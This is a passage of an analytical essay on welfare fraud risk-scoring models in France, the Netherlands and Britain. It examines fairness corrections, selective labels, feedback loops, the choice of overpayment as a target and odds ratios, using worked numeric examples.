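In *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011), Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed including the sensitive trait when training the model, so that other features don't stand in for it, and then scoring every new person as if they had the average value of that trait. They illustrated this with an American programme that predicts which unemployed people are likely to use up their benefits.

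For Ruth's agency, this would work as follows. Take 1,000 claimants, of whom 500 have not moved, 200 have moved once, 150 twice, 100 three times and 50 four times. With the earlier assumptions, 300 of them are in hardship. The agency collects data on hardship for its training cases and fits a model with both features, which gives each move 1 point and hardship 6. When it scores a claimant, it ignores her actual circumstances and adds the average hardship effect, 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 points, for everyone. The score is then

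3 + 1.8 + number of moves.

A person with four moves now scores 8.8 instead of 12.4, whether poor or secure. As with FairOD, the agency needs hardship data only for the training cases and can collect it through a survey. But Pope and Sydnor want each feature to count only for its own contribution, and they don't try to equalize results across groups.

The gap between the groups' average scores falls from 3.1 points to 1.4. A gap remains because people in hardship have moved twice on average, compared with 0.6 times for the others, and moves do bring errors in this example.

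The method also doesn't necessarily change who gets investigated. If moves are the only feature, a model that adds 1 point per move ranks people in the same order as one that adds 2.2, with the 50 people who moved four times at the top. The method can change the ranking when the model also scores other evidence. Suppose another claimant has never moved, but the rent she declared doesn't match her landlord's figure, and this mismatch, which has nothing to do with hardship, adds 5 points. Under the original model, Ruth's four moves add 8.8 points, so she ranks above the other claimant. After the correction, they add 4, so she ranks below her.

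The method also depends on how well the survey measures hardship. If the survey covers only income, the weight on moves still reflects debt and insecure housing, as it would without the correction. The method also treats the recorded errors as accurate, so it can't correct for training data in which investigators checked poor people more closely. In models where features interact, such as decision trees, designers have to score each person many times with different values for hardship and average the results. If hardship does raise the risk of errors, the agency deliberately gives up some accuracy. Whether it should do so depends on whether a public body may hold hardship against people.

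### Economic situation as a legal ground

Most discrimination laws don't treat economic status as a protected characteristic. Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, and economic situation is not among them. In the United States, as Fagan describes, universities may recruit students by socioeconomic status even though it is correlated with race. Lenders that can show income is related to creditworthiness may require a minimum income for an overdraft, even though this will exclude more women and minority applicants. In these arguments, income is usually the apparently neutral feature that people suspect is a proxy for race or sex.

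By contrast, France's Law 2008-496 forbids discrimination because of a person's particular vulnerability resulting from their economic situation (*la particulière vulnérabilité résultant de sa situation économique*). It also forbids discrimination because of place of residence. Unequal treatment can still be lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means are necessary and appropriate.

Fifteen organisations challenged the French scoring system before the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, in October 2024. Ten more, including the European Network Against Racism (ENAR), had joined them by January 2026, according to ENAR's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). The organisations expected a public hearing that spring.

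One dispute is about who counts as vulnerable. CNAF told the court that being a student, being economically inactive or receiving housing benefit is not a protected ground. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh replied that everyone who receives social benefits is economically vulnerable, since the benefits exist to support people financially. That argument is too broad, because if every claimant is equally protected, a court cannot use the ground to distinguish between claimants or to find that a model disadvantages the vulnerable ones. The word "particular" in the statute suggests that vulnerability is a matter of degree. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh also claimed in the filing that inactive people have no income because they are neither employed nor unemployed, but this overlooks pensioners, whose scores the French model lowers.

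Having a child who is a student is another such feature. The plaintiffs argue in their later filing that using it discriminates partly on the basis of economic vulnerability, because a student's fees and rent often strain the household's budget. The Caf explained the feature in its notes as a sign of instability. Both explanations link a neutral-looking fact about a family to a form of hardship, but neither side has shown which one accounts for the weight the model gives it.

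The more important dispute is about income itself. The Caf concedes that its model uses variables that reflect people's economic situation and targets low-income households more than better-off ones. It considers this unavoidable because many benefits depend on income, and these are the most prone to overpayment. According to minutes from CNAF, the only alternative is random selection, which would mean giving up targeting altogether.

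Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh answers that CNAF has confused using a low income to calculate a benefit, which does the claimant no harm, with using it to decide whose home to inspect, which is harmful.

Investigators have to look at income to check a means-tested claim, but a lower income doesn't have to raise the chance of being investigated. This distinction exposes a gap in the agency's argument. An agency can compare the income a person declared with the figure from the employer and select the files where they differ. The French offices already run many checks of this kind, which use income data without treating low income as a warning sign. Random selection is therefore not the only alternative, even if it is the simplest.

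An amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale would make checks random unless there were information pointing to fraud, and would forbid the agency to consider household income, family situation or receipt of a benefit. Random checks would still find many overpayments in France, where 18 per cent of randomly checked files contained a large, long-running overpayment. But the Caf points out that random selection would increase checks on households with no income, which its model selects less often than households with low incomes.

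The Défenseure des droits, France's official rights watchdog, gave the court an opinion in October 2025. The plaintiffs' lawyer quotes the watchdog as saying that CNAF had not given enough information to show that the extra checks on protected groups were necessary and appropriate, and had not shown that there was no indirect discrimination. ENAR says the opinion confirms serious discrimination, which is a stronger claim than the quoted words make. The difference matters less in court, because French law requires an agency to justify itself once there is enough evidence to presume discrimination.

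### Equal treatment among people who are all poor

To show that a model treats people unequally, critics have to compare benefit claimants with one another. A comparison with the whole population would show checks falling mainly on the poor, but that is true of any check on a means-tested benefit, even if the agency picks claimants at random. That pattern may justify a complaint about a state that pursues benefit claimants harder than tax evaders, but no change to the model would resolve it.

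Suppose Ruth's agency can investigate 50 of the 1,000 claimants in the example. Who they are, and how many wrong claims it can expect to find, depends on how it chooses:

| How the agency picks 50 people | In hardship | Secure | Wrong claims found |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 15 | 35 | 2.9 |
| Same rate for both groups, most moves first | 15 | 35 | 4.1 |
| Most moves first | 45 | 5 | 6.2 |
| Highest risk, using moves and hardship | 50 | 0 | 6.5 |

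One idea of equality is that poorer and better-off claimants should face the same chance of an investigation. Selection by the count of moves falls far short of this standard. It picks out 15 per cent of the people in hardship and 0.7 per cent of the others, and each figure is almost the same when only people with correct claims are counted. The agency could equalise the rates and still find more wrong claims than a random draw would, but it would find about two fewer than it does now.

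Equal treatment could also mean that people with the same risk face the same chance of an investigation. Selecting people by their number of moves fails this test too. It selects five secure people whose risk is 7 per cent and passes over 70 people in hardship who have moved three times and whose risk is 12 per cent. Correcting this inequality puts 50 poor people on the list and no one else. An advocate for claimants and a manager at the agency could therefore both call for equal treatment but want opposite changes to the model. In this example, the manager's version finds less than one extra wrong claim, which makes it hard to defend, but with other numbers it might find many more.

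The table's two groups also depend on the income threshold. A threshold at the minimum wage would put households with no income in the same group as those whose pay is low and changes every month. The French model targets the second kind of household more than the first, so the average for everyone below the threshold could look acceptable while families with irregular work faced far more checks than anyone else. These families are also likely to be among those who keep having to move.

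## What models learn from past investigations

The examples about hardship and moving assumed that someone knew how many claims in each group were wrong. An agency knows this only for the claims it has checked, and it rarely chooses those at random. Researchers call the results selective labels, because outcomes are known only for people selected by an earlier decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. A court that keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether he would have returned for trial, so a program trained on past cases can learn only from the people whom judges released.

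Medicine has the same problem. If a hospital does biopsies only on patients who already look ill, it can't tell how well a cheaper test works on everyone else. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work on this from 1983, under the name "verification bias".

### One agency, three training sets

Suppose an agency has 10,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 move often. In each group, one claim in ten is wrong, so 100 frequent movers and 900 other people have a wrong claim. Caseworkers distrust frequent movers and investigate half of them, but only 5 per cent of the rest. That makes 500 investigations of frequent movers and 450 of other people. A model trained on the results will learn different things depending on how the agency chose whom to investigate and what it recorded about the people it didn't investigate.

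| Training data | Wrong claims among frequent movers | Wrong claims among others |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with uninvestigated people recorded as clean | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 45 of 9,000 (0.5%) |
| Only investigated people, drawn at random within each group | 50 of 500 (10%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |
| Only investigated people, but tips led to 200 of the frequent movers | 75 of 500 (15%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |

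If the agency records uninvestigated people as clean, frequent movers look ten times as risky as other people only because caseworkers investigated them at ten times the rate.

Investigating a group heavily does not by itself make a model rate that group as risky. If the agency trains the model only on people it investigated, and it chose those people at random within each group, the bias disappears, even though frequent movers make up 53 per cent of the training cases and 10 per cent of claimants.

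Tips can reintroduce bias against frequent movers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 frequent movers have wrong claims, the same 10 per cent rate as other people. Neighbours and officials report 200 of the movers and are right 30 per cent of the time, so investigating those reports uncovers 60 wrong claims. The other 800 movers have 40 wrong claims, or 5 per cent, and the agency finds 15 of them by investigating 300 of these people at random. In total, 75 of the 500 movers investigated have wrong claims, or 15 per cent. The model has no record of the tips, so it attributes the higher rate to moving. Poor tips would have the opposite effect. If they were right only 5 per cent of the time, the rate among investigated movers would drop to about 9 per cent, and frequent movers would look slightly safer than other people.

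*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that selective labels cause more trouble when the person who selects cases has information that the program lacks. Here that information is a tip phoned in by a neighbour. An agency that recorded each tip could correct the error by weighting its cases. Each of the 300 people it drew at random stands for 800 ÷ 300, or 2.67, frequent movers, so their 15 wrong claims count as 40. Adding the 60 from tips gives 100 out of 1,000, the true rate. But this works only if everyone had some chance of being in the random draw. If the agency never investigates home owners without a tip, it cannot use weighting to estimate how many of them have wrong claims.

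### What Rotterdam trained on

Rotterdam's training data most resembled the example with tips. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had chosen people for interviews through random samples, themed studies and the risk model, and had added all the results to the training data. A themed study could cover a demographic group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Some cases also came from anonymous tips.

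About half of the people in the training data had a violation on record, compared with about 21 per cent in a random sample. This excess could be harmless if it raised everyone's score equally, because the city investigated the highest-ranked people first. But it distorts the ranking if tips and themed studies inflated the rate more for some groups than for others. Lighthouse Reports thinks this very likely but could not determine which groups were affected, because the city withheld the labels.

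Some groups were barely represented in Rotterdam's training data. It included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set of the same size would have included about 880. Age was also the most important feature in the model, so young claimants' scores were based on very few examples of people like them.

Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the city's account of building an earlier version of the model, shows a similar gap for people who share a home. Dutch welfare rules call them *kostendelers*, or cost-sharers. They made up only 2 per cent of the training cases (515 people) and 11 per cent of all claimants, but 56 per cent of the high-scoring people the city investigated in its pilot.

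The report describes an error in an early version of the model, which linked recorded addresses outside Rotterdam, for instance in Breda or Suriname, to an unusually high rate of wrong claims. Only Rotterdam residents can get welfare from the city, so the project team concluded that these files had almost certainly listed a Rotterdam address until an investigator discovered the real one and entered it. The model was therefore using information that didn't exist in the file before the investigation. The team then reconstructed each file as it had stood just before the investigation, which is the right remedy but requires a database that keeps old values.

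Another of the team's choices made people look riskier if they had been investigated often. When someone had several investigations, the team used the first one that found a violation. Suppose every investigation has a one-in-five chance of finding a violation. Someone the city investigated once then has a 20 per cent chance of entering the data as a violator, and someone it investigated three times has a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³), even if the two are equally honest.

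### Contact with the welfare office

The project team knew that its training cases were unrepresentative, so it compared investigated people with all claimants on 436 features. The groups differed by more than chance on 327 of them, but only 33 differences were medium-sized and none were large. About half of those 33 features counted contacts with the welfare office. Investigated people averaged 29 appointments in their notes, compared with 11 for all claimants. The team inferred that people had to come to the city's attention before being investigated, perhaps because many tips came from city staff. It judged the differences small enough to continue, provided it tested the model on a random sample.

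The random sample was a good idea, but comparing features could not have shown whether the investigations would bias the model. In the invented agency, frequent movers make up 53 per cent of investigated people whether caseworkers pick them at random or partly follow tips. The comparison would look the same in both cases, yet only the tips produce a biased model. Detecting the bias requires knowing whether investigated people have more wrong claims than *similar* people whom nobody investigated, and the features don't include that information.

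The model used in the pilot drew on 97 features, of which nine did most of the work. Nearly all of the nine described the city's dealings with a claimant. The averages for five of them were:

| Feature | High-scoring group | Random group |
|---|---|---|
| Entries filled in under "personal characteristics" | 31.4 | 26.6 |
| Appointments in the past year | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| Earlier investigations | 1.65 | 0.35 |
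| Contacts about documents | 51 | 27 |
| Total time in housing, apparently in days | 4,804 | 11,176 |

The housing figures come to about 13 and 31 years. Much of that gap probably reflects age, since the high-scoring group was 13 years younger on average. Gemeente Rotterdam also warns that the links between features and scores were complex and non-linear, so these averages don't show whether any feature raised a score, or by how much.

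The most important feature was how much staff had written about a person. The team saw this as a success, because the model had combined knowledge scattered across thousands of small records. But the team also asked, without answering, whether people with a lot of contact were more likely to commit fraud or only more likely to be caught. People in upheaval have more to discuss with a welfare office, and so do people about to leave welfare. By the time the city investigated, 8 per cent of the high-scoring group had left for work or study, compared with 3 per cent of the random group. They suspected that frequent contact predicts both good and bad endings to a claim, and that the model had learned only about the bad ones.

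### The pilot and its critics

In 2017, Rotterdam tested the model in the field. The city drew one group at random from the 1,000 highest-scoring claimants and another from all claimants, then mixed the names so that investigators didn't know who belonged to which group.

| Result | High-scoring group | Random group |
|---|---|---|
| People investigated | 151 | 101 |
| City stopped the benefit | 22.5% | 8.9% |
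| City demanded money back | 23.8% | 24.8% |
| Either or both | 40.4% | 30.7% |

This is better evidence than most agencies have. The city concluded that the model worked, and the difference in stopped benefits is too large to attribute to chance. The difference in the overall hit rate is less certain (p = 0.13). Given the small numbers, the model's true advantage could plausibly have been anything from −2 to +22 percentage points. The model made no difference to how often the city demanded money back. Older selections based on simple profiles, such as men who lived alone, had led to stopped benefits about as often as the model's.

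The pilot also shows how badly selective labels can mislead an agency that tests a model only on old investigations. In the laboratory phase, 84 per cent of the 1,000 test cases that one version of the model ranked highest contained violations. In the field, the figure for people from the top 1,000 was 40 per cent. The versions differed somewhat, but the main reason for the drop is probably that about half of the old cases contained a violation. The project team had warned that the model would not match its laboratory figures in the field.

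Lighthouse Reports showed the performance curve of the version Rotterdam used in 2020 and 2021 to Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist, who called it "essentially random guessing". The curve plots the share of wrong claims a model catches against the share of correct claims it flags, at every possible cut-off. Rotterdam's was only slightly above the line for random selection, yet the city rated the model 50 per cent better than chance in its internal documents.

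These judgements are compatible. The curve covers the whole list, while the city investigated only the top of it, where even a weak model may do somewhat better than chance. If "50 per cent better" refers to the hit rate, investigators would find about 315 violations in 1,000 cases instead of 210. That is a real gain for the city, but they would find nothing wrong with the other 685 people the model flagged, so Mitchell had good reason to think it unfit for use.

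### When findings become data

If the invented agency records uninvestigated people as clean, its next round of investigations can make its data more misleading. Suppose the data show wrong claims for 5 per cent of frequent movers and 0.5 per cent of other people. A model trained on this data puts frequent movers at the top of the list. The agency has the staff for 950 investigations, and next year it uses them all on frequent movers. It finds 95 wrong claims among them and none among other people, whom it didn't investigate. The new data show 9.5 per cent for frequent movers and zero for everyone else, although the true rate is still 10 per cent in both groups.

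Researchers call this a feedback loop, and the best-known studies of it concern the police. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated using the program PredPol to look for drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared its predictions with a synthetic population of likely drug users based on public health data. The program kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved further and further from the estimated rate of drug use.

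In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used an urn to model how the crimes police find affect where they patrol next. The urn holds red balls for one district and black balls for another. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to patrol, put it back, and add another of the same colour if they find a crime. If both districts have the same crime rate, the mix of colours settles at a level that depends on luck and the starting mix. If the police find crime on 10 per cent of visits to one district and 11 per cent to the other, they eventually go only to the second.

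The researchers also ran the urn model with figures for the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 57 per cent of patrols to the busier district, but the simulation eventually sent all of them there.

The loop occurs only if the program learns from what the police find on the patrols it recommends, counts those discoveries without adjusting for the number of visits, and has no other information. If residents' reports of crime carry the same weight as crimes the police discover themselves, the researchers' formula gives the busier district about 60 per cent of patrols, which is only slightly too many. That result assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere. Tips about benefit claimants may be much less even, because a neighbour can more easily notice a boyfriend's car outside a crowded block of flats than savings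 in a bank account.

Ensign and colleagues found that they could stop the loop by discarding some of the data. If police spend 90 per cent of their days in one district, the program ignores 90 per cent of the crimes they find there and 10 per cent of those they find in the other. In the simulations, this brought patrols back to roughly the right proportions. The method corrects for unequal attention in the same way as the weights in the tips example. The proofs cover only two districts and a program that uses only past counts, so they show how a loop arises but not how strong it is in a benefit system.

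Rotterdam met these conditions only in part. It recorded investigations that found nothing, so its model could learn the rate at which investigations found violations instead of a raw count. But the city retrained the model every year, partly on cases the model had chosen, and the pilot version used the number of earlier investigations as a feature. Everyone in the high-scoring group already appeared in the city's fraud records, because of either a full investigation or only a report, compared with 31 per cent of the random group. In those records, 88 per cent of the high-scoring group had a past investigation with a negative result, which apparently means that it found no violation.

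The project team warned that the city would keep returning to people it had once suspected, that they would struggle to shake off the stigma, and that the model could reinforce itself while other groups went unnoticed. It suggested building separate models for repeat offenders and for people with no history of fraud. The warning was about the design, and the team had not measured a feedback loop in operation.

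### Dutch neighbourhood projects

A feedback loop can form without a trained model. Dutch authorities have repeatedly singled out poor neighbourhoods for benefit fraud searches. Lighthouse Reports' *Digital profiling of Dutch low income, minority neighbourhoods spirals* (2024) draws on information requests to 21 municipalities. In Kerkrade, officials targeted areas where many people were on welfare, and one of their risk indicators for home checks was being a single mother on welfare whose child's father was unknown. Hoge Vucht, the poorest neighbourhood in Breda, was the subject of at least six profiling projects.

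One data protection officer described the loop to colleagues: "We will find fraud here because we have looked". The officer predicted that the results would strengthen the belief that poor areas have more fraud. To test that belief, a city would also have to check random people in richer areas and compare the fraud rates.

In Rotterdam, a selection called "1.000 op Zuid" (a thousand in the south) had a hit rate of 32 per cent. A later random sample in a regeneration area in the same part of the city had a rate of 16 per cent after about 1,000 investigations, lower than the 24 per cent in a random sample from 2015. These figures suggest that a high hit rate from a targeted project is a poor guide to how common fraud is in an area. They don't prove that the south has less fraud than elsewhere, because the investigations took place at different times and perhaps used different methods.

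The outcomes of neighbourhood-based projects to detect benefit fraud can make bad training data. In Gelderland, a project that used family relations, water consumption and age led investigators to Fatima, a young woman with multiple sclerosis. The authorities accused her of living with her parents and stopped her welfare payments, although she was entitled to them whether or not she lived there. In a model's training data, her case would count as a successful detection of fraud. In November 2023, the Dutch government announced that it would halt all such projects.

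### Britain's Housing Benefit reviews

Britain has used risk scores to choose Housing Benefit claims for review on a far larger scale. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs the model, and local councils review the claims. The reviews became mandatory in April 2020, according to DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* (2020). According to Runnymede Borough Council's *Housing benefit accuracy*, the model predicts the probability that a claimant's circumstances have changed, and each council receives part of a national list of the 400,000 highest-scoring claims. If a council has money to review more claims than it has high scores, DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative frequently asked questions* advises it to consider the claims with the next highest scores.

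DWP justified the scheme with a pilot in which two out of three high-risk claims were being paid at the wrong rate. After the scheme had been in use for three years, the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) put the cost of checking correct claims at about £4.4 million, or roughly £22 for each person wrongly flagged. Cornerstone Barristers' *Local authority agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit* (2024) reports that critics put the accuracy of the flags below 40 per cent.

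Part of the fall may come from the size of the list, because an agency should expect fewer wrong claims further down a ranking. A hit rate below 40 per cent is also hard to interpret without the base rate, and outsiders can't easily compare the two using current figures. DWP calculates an indicator of each council's performance, but its *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Indicator* explains that DWP shares the data with councils and does not publish it.

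The barristers' client was a single mother of three in temporary accommodation. In 2021, her council ended her Housing Benefit because she had not provided information, and she was left with more than £20,000 of rent arrears. Her lawyers suspected that the risk score had triggered the review but did not prove it. A case like hers could enter the data as a wrong claim because a letter went unanswered, as with the benefits that Toeslagen stopped over missing documents. People who move often are presumably more likely to miss such letters.

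Recently DWP has asked councils to review whole groups of claimants. Lewes and Eastbourne Councils' *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* describes a request to review every pension-age claim without Pension Credit in 2025-26, and Cheshire East Council's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* describes the same request for 2026-27. Checking everyone avoids selective labels within the group, because earlier suspicion doesn't affect which claimants' outcomes the council learns. But it provides no information about working-age tenants, and it can be harsh on those reviewed. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* tells claimants that being selected doesn't mean they are under suspicion, but also that the council will suspend their claim if they don't complete the review within a month.

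### What random checks cost and what they miss

The French family benefit offices (Caf) avoided most of these problems by training their 2026 model only on 12,000 files from two years of random checks. France's national audit office examines whether the sample is representative. The Caf also left past checks and disputes out of the model's features and froze the model for several years, so that the checks it prompts can't change its weights.

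Random checks add little work for an organisation of Caf's size. Its staff carried out about 2.6 million checks in 2024, and a year's 6,000 random files equal roughly 0.2 per cent of that number. Even if every random file required a home visit, the visits would equal less than 7 per cent of the year's 91,000 in-person checks. The burden on claimants is harder to dismiss, because 82 per cent of the randomly checked files contained no large, long-running overpayment, and nobody had any particular reason to suspect the people concerned.

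A smaller agency also finds fewer violations when it picks some cases at random. At the hit rates in Rotterdam's pilot, 1,000 investigations from the top of the list would find about 404 violations. If the city chose 100 of the 1,000 at random instead, it would find about 394, or ten fewer. The random draw would give the city an estimate of the base rate, a fair sample for testing the model, and some information about people it would otherwise never investigate.

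The random sample would also help the agency check for unfair treatment. An agency can compare how often it flags different groups without knowing any outcomes, but to compare false positive rates it needs to know whose claims were correct. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies using a second model to predict the missing outcomes. This costs less than investigating, but if the second model learns from cases that came from tips, it may reproduce the error the agency is using it to find.

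Random samples give imprecise estimates for small groups. If 1 per cent of French claimants had moved four times in three years, the 12,000 files would include about 120 of them. If their true error rate were 10 per cent, the sample could easily show anything from 5 to 15 per cent, so chance could distort the estimate as much as tips do. An agency could oversample frequent movers and weight the results to correct for it, but it would then investigate more people like Ruth.

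A frozen model also goes out of date. The previous French model used data from October 2015 to March 2017 and came into use in late 2019, so it didn't reflect later reforms of in-work and housing benefits. The new model's data ends in March 2023, before income declarations became automatic, so the Caf had to build a second version. An agency can keep its model current without creating a feedback loop by retraining it on fresh random samples, but it has to continue paying for them.

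Selecting files at random does not ensure that investigators search them all equally thoroughly. Suppose 12 per cent of claims are wrong, both among people who move often and among everyone else. Suppose also that investigators who see four addresses search the whole file and find every error, but find only two-thirds of the errors in files with fewer addresses. A random sample would then show error rates of 12 per cent for frequent movers and 8 per cent for everyone else. Rotterdam hid from its investigators which group a person belonged to, but they still saw the person's circumstances. An agency could test for uneven searching by having a second investigator recheck some of the files in which the first found nothing.

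Random checks also don't remove real differences between people or change what the agency counts as a violation. If each move really does carry a risk of an honest mistake, a model trained on a fair sample will still rank Ruth near the top.

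## How the choice of target steers suspicion towards the poor

Even a model trained on a fair sample with correct labels can send investigators to the wrong people. Suppose a benefits agency wants to find fraud but trains its model to predict overpayments, because they are easier to prove. Of its 1,000 claimants, 100 have wages that change every month. The agency has overpaid 30 of these 100, and two of those 30 committed fraud. It has overpaid 45 of the other 900, and 18 of those 45 committed fraud.

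The fraud rate is 2 per cent both among people with irregular wages and among everyone else, but the overpayment rate is 30 per cent for irregular earners and 5 per cent for the rest. A model that predicts overpayments well will therefore rate irregular earners as about six times as risky. Testing its accuracy won't reveal the problem, because the test also uses overpayments as the target.

### What the French model looks for

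France's new family benefits model predicts whether a household's file contains an overpayment that has lasted at least six months and totals at least €600. The Caf found such overpayments in 18 per cent of the files it checked at random. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, an analysis of earlier versions with the newspaper Le Monde, puts the threshold at €600 a month. That figure is almost certainly too high, because the Caf's note gives €600 as the total for both the old and new models, which it works out as an average of €100 a month.

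The Caf gives two reasons for this target. About 60 per cent of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10 per cent of underpayments, so it prioritises overpayments. The six-month minimum excludes errors that would probably disappear without a check. The €600 threshold has not risen since 2018, although benefits have, so the model now targets errors that are smaller in real terms.

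A training manual that Le Monde obtained gives further reasons for choosing this target. It describes the target as "neither too rare nor too frequent" and notes that it covers 98 per cent of fraudulent payments. The 12,000 sampled files contain about 2,160 overpayments that meet the target's definition, far more examples than proven fraud would have supplied. Even though the target covers nearly all fraud, most of the people it includes could be honest.

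The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net believes that money also influenced the choice of target. Its *Family Branch of the French Welfare System* (2022) reports that the offices apparently began with proven fraud cases and soon switched to overpayments. Errors are more common than fraud and easier to establish, so each check brings in more money.

### How to read an odds ratio

The French model is a logistic regression, the same kind of formula that produced Ruth's 0.13. The Caf has published the effect of each feature as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A feature's odds ratio is the number it multiplies those odds by, compared with a reference category, when all other features are held fixed. Ruth's weight of 0.4 per move corresponds to an odds ratio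 of e^0.4, or 1.49, so her four moves multiply her odds by 1.49⁴, or about 5.

The table gives separate odds ratios for the model's two parts, which cover payments made before and since income declarations became automatic.

| Feature (reference category) | Odds ratio, before | Odds ratio, since | Share of sampled files | Share of these with a long, large overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-work benefit above €250 a month (none) | 2.7 | 2.6 | 7% | 42% |
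| All benefits above €1,400 a month (under €200) | 1.9 | 2.9 | 5% | 33% |
| Two or more changes in entitlement to minimum income benefit (none) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4% | 37% |
| Income below 0.4 of the minimum wage (no income) | 1 | 1 | 12% | 26% |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage (no income) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20% | 4% |
| A guardian manages the file (no guardian) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 6% |

An odds ratio of 2.7 multiplies the odds of an overpayment by 2.7, not the probability. If a household would otherwise have a 10 per cent risk, its odds are 0.11. Multiplying by 2.7 gives odds of 0.30, or a probability of 23 per cent. A risk of 50 per cent would rise to 73 per cent.

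The model's odds ratios also differ from a simple comparison of groups. Among households with more than €250 of in-work benefit, 42 per cent had a long, large overpayment, compared with 11 per cent of households that received none of the benefit. Those figures alone give an odds ratio of 5.9. The model's is lower, at 2.7, because it also accounts for other features that these households tend to share, such as higher benefits overall.

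The model gives a lower risk score to people who have a guardian, a professional who manages the affairs of an adult who can't manage alone, including the benefit forms. The Caf attributes the lower risk to this help with declarations. People with guardians may also have steadier incomes, so help with forms may not explain the whole effect. But if competent help with forms can cut the odds by 70 per cent, much of the "risk" in the score is probably difficulty with paperwork.

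### Small incomes that keep changing

Long, large overpayments occurred in 26 per cent of households with a very low income and 15 per cent of those with no income. The income feature gives both groups an odds ratio of 1, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The difference enters the score through other features, especially in-work benefit, which people receive only if they earn something.

To see how this works, suppose that a household in the reference category for every feature has a 5 per cent risk. The odds ratios for payments since the reform then give these results for some invented households:

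| Household | Odds multiplied by | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Couple, both working, with at least twice the minimum wage | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 2% |
| Single person with no income, on minimum income benefit all year | 1.8 | 9% |
| The same person with a guardian | 1.8 × 0.3 = 0.54 | 3% |
| Single person with small, changing wages, over €250 of in-work benefit and two changes in minimum income benefit | 1.8 × 2.6 × 1.8 = 8.4 | 31% |

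The 1.8 in the last three rows is for receiving between €200 and €1,400 a month in benefits. The person with changing wages has by far the highest score, but is not the poorest in the table.

Varying wages are hard to declare. People on in-work benefit or minimum income benefit have to report their income every three months, and the amount they receive depends on it. Suppose a cleaner misunderstands which figure on her payslip to enter, a mistake her neighbour with no wages can't make. She receives €100 a month too much as a result. After two declarations, she has been overpaid €600 over six months and meets the target.

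Better-off families are unlikely to meet the target partly because they receive so little in benefits. A household that receives €90 a month would have to be overpaid its entire benefit for seven months to reach €600. This effect, which the Caf calls mechanical, follows from setting the threshold in euros and would exist even if rich and poor families made mistakes equally often.

Automatic income declarations should prevent many of the cleaner's mistakes. They became general in March 2025, and the score covers the past 24 months, so by December 2026 the part of the model for the new system accounts for about seven-eighths of most scores. That part still multiplies the odds by 2.6 for a high in-work benefit, and by 2.9 for people who have at least twice corrected the pre-filled income downwards by more than €150 a month on average, if specialist staff haven't checked the corrections. Such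 corrections could be false, or right because an employer's data was wrong. In the sample, 48 per cent of these households had a long, large overpayment.

### Errors presented as suspicion

Only 7 per cent of the checks prompted by the previous model in 2024 found fraud, while about 154,000 did not. The Caf points out that the model accounted for 26 per cent of all the fraud that the offices detected, although it prompted under 1 per cent of their checks. Most of the other checks were automatic data exchanges, so the comparison makes the model look more effective than it is.

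Lighthouse Reports obtained results for more than 700,000 investigations since 2019. In 35 per cent of them, the household had to repay money. The average repayment was €821 across all investigations, or about €2,300 for each household that had to repay. In 17 per cent, the agency owed the household money.

The agency has cited these underpayments in its defence, and they matter to the families who were owed money. But random checks in 2016 and 2017 found underpayments in about 15 per cent of files. The model was therefore hardly better than chance at finding people who were owed money, as we would expect when the target leaves out underpayments.

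The agency has described the model's purpose in several ways. In 2022 it announced that the system detected "behaviour in the files of beneficiaries" that might represent an error, according to the court application published by Amnesty International (2024). A year later it told Lighthouse Reports that the aim was to sort files by complexity. That seems to fit the odds ratios better, but if complexity is the problem, the agency could offer help with declarations instead of sending an inspector. The Caf does plan to use the new model to guide its efforts to prevent overpayments.

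La Quadrature du Net argues that managers knew from the start whom the model would select. It quotes a former head of fraud prevention who wrote in 2006 that overpayments came from the complexity of the benefits, above all those linked to precariousness. This is good evidence that the agency could foresee the result, but weaker evidence for the group's stronger claim that the model "deliberately" targets the poor, since a manager can foresee an effect without wanting it.

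If officials can't explain why an algorithm selected a file, they can't show that the selection was fair. Yet La Quadrature du Net's *CAF* quotes a former director of the agency as calling its algorithm "the opposite of discrimination" because no one could explain why it had picked a file. The published odds ratios now make an explanation possible.

Amnesty International's *France* lists low income, unemployment, a disadvantaged neighbourhood, high rent and work combined with a disability among the features that raised scores. It did not examine individual cases. The list comes from older code. The 2026 model no longer uses neighbourhood or disability benefits, but the objection about low and unstable income still applies.

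Lighthouse Reports compared profiles using the model in use from 2014 to 2020, which had 33 features, including how many addresses a claimant had lived at. A family with a stable income scored 0.33 on average, and a person who worked and received disability benefit scored 0.66, above the cut-off of about 0.6. These averages don't describe real people, because the journalists took the highest and lowest possible scores for each profile and averaged the curve between them, without knowing which combinations of features were common.

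### The case before the Conseil d'État

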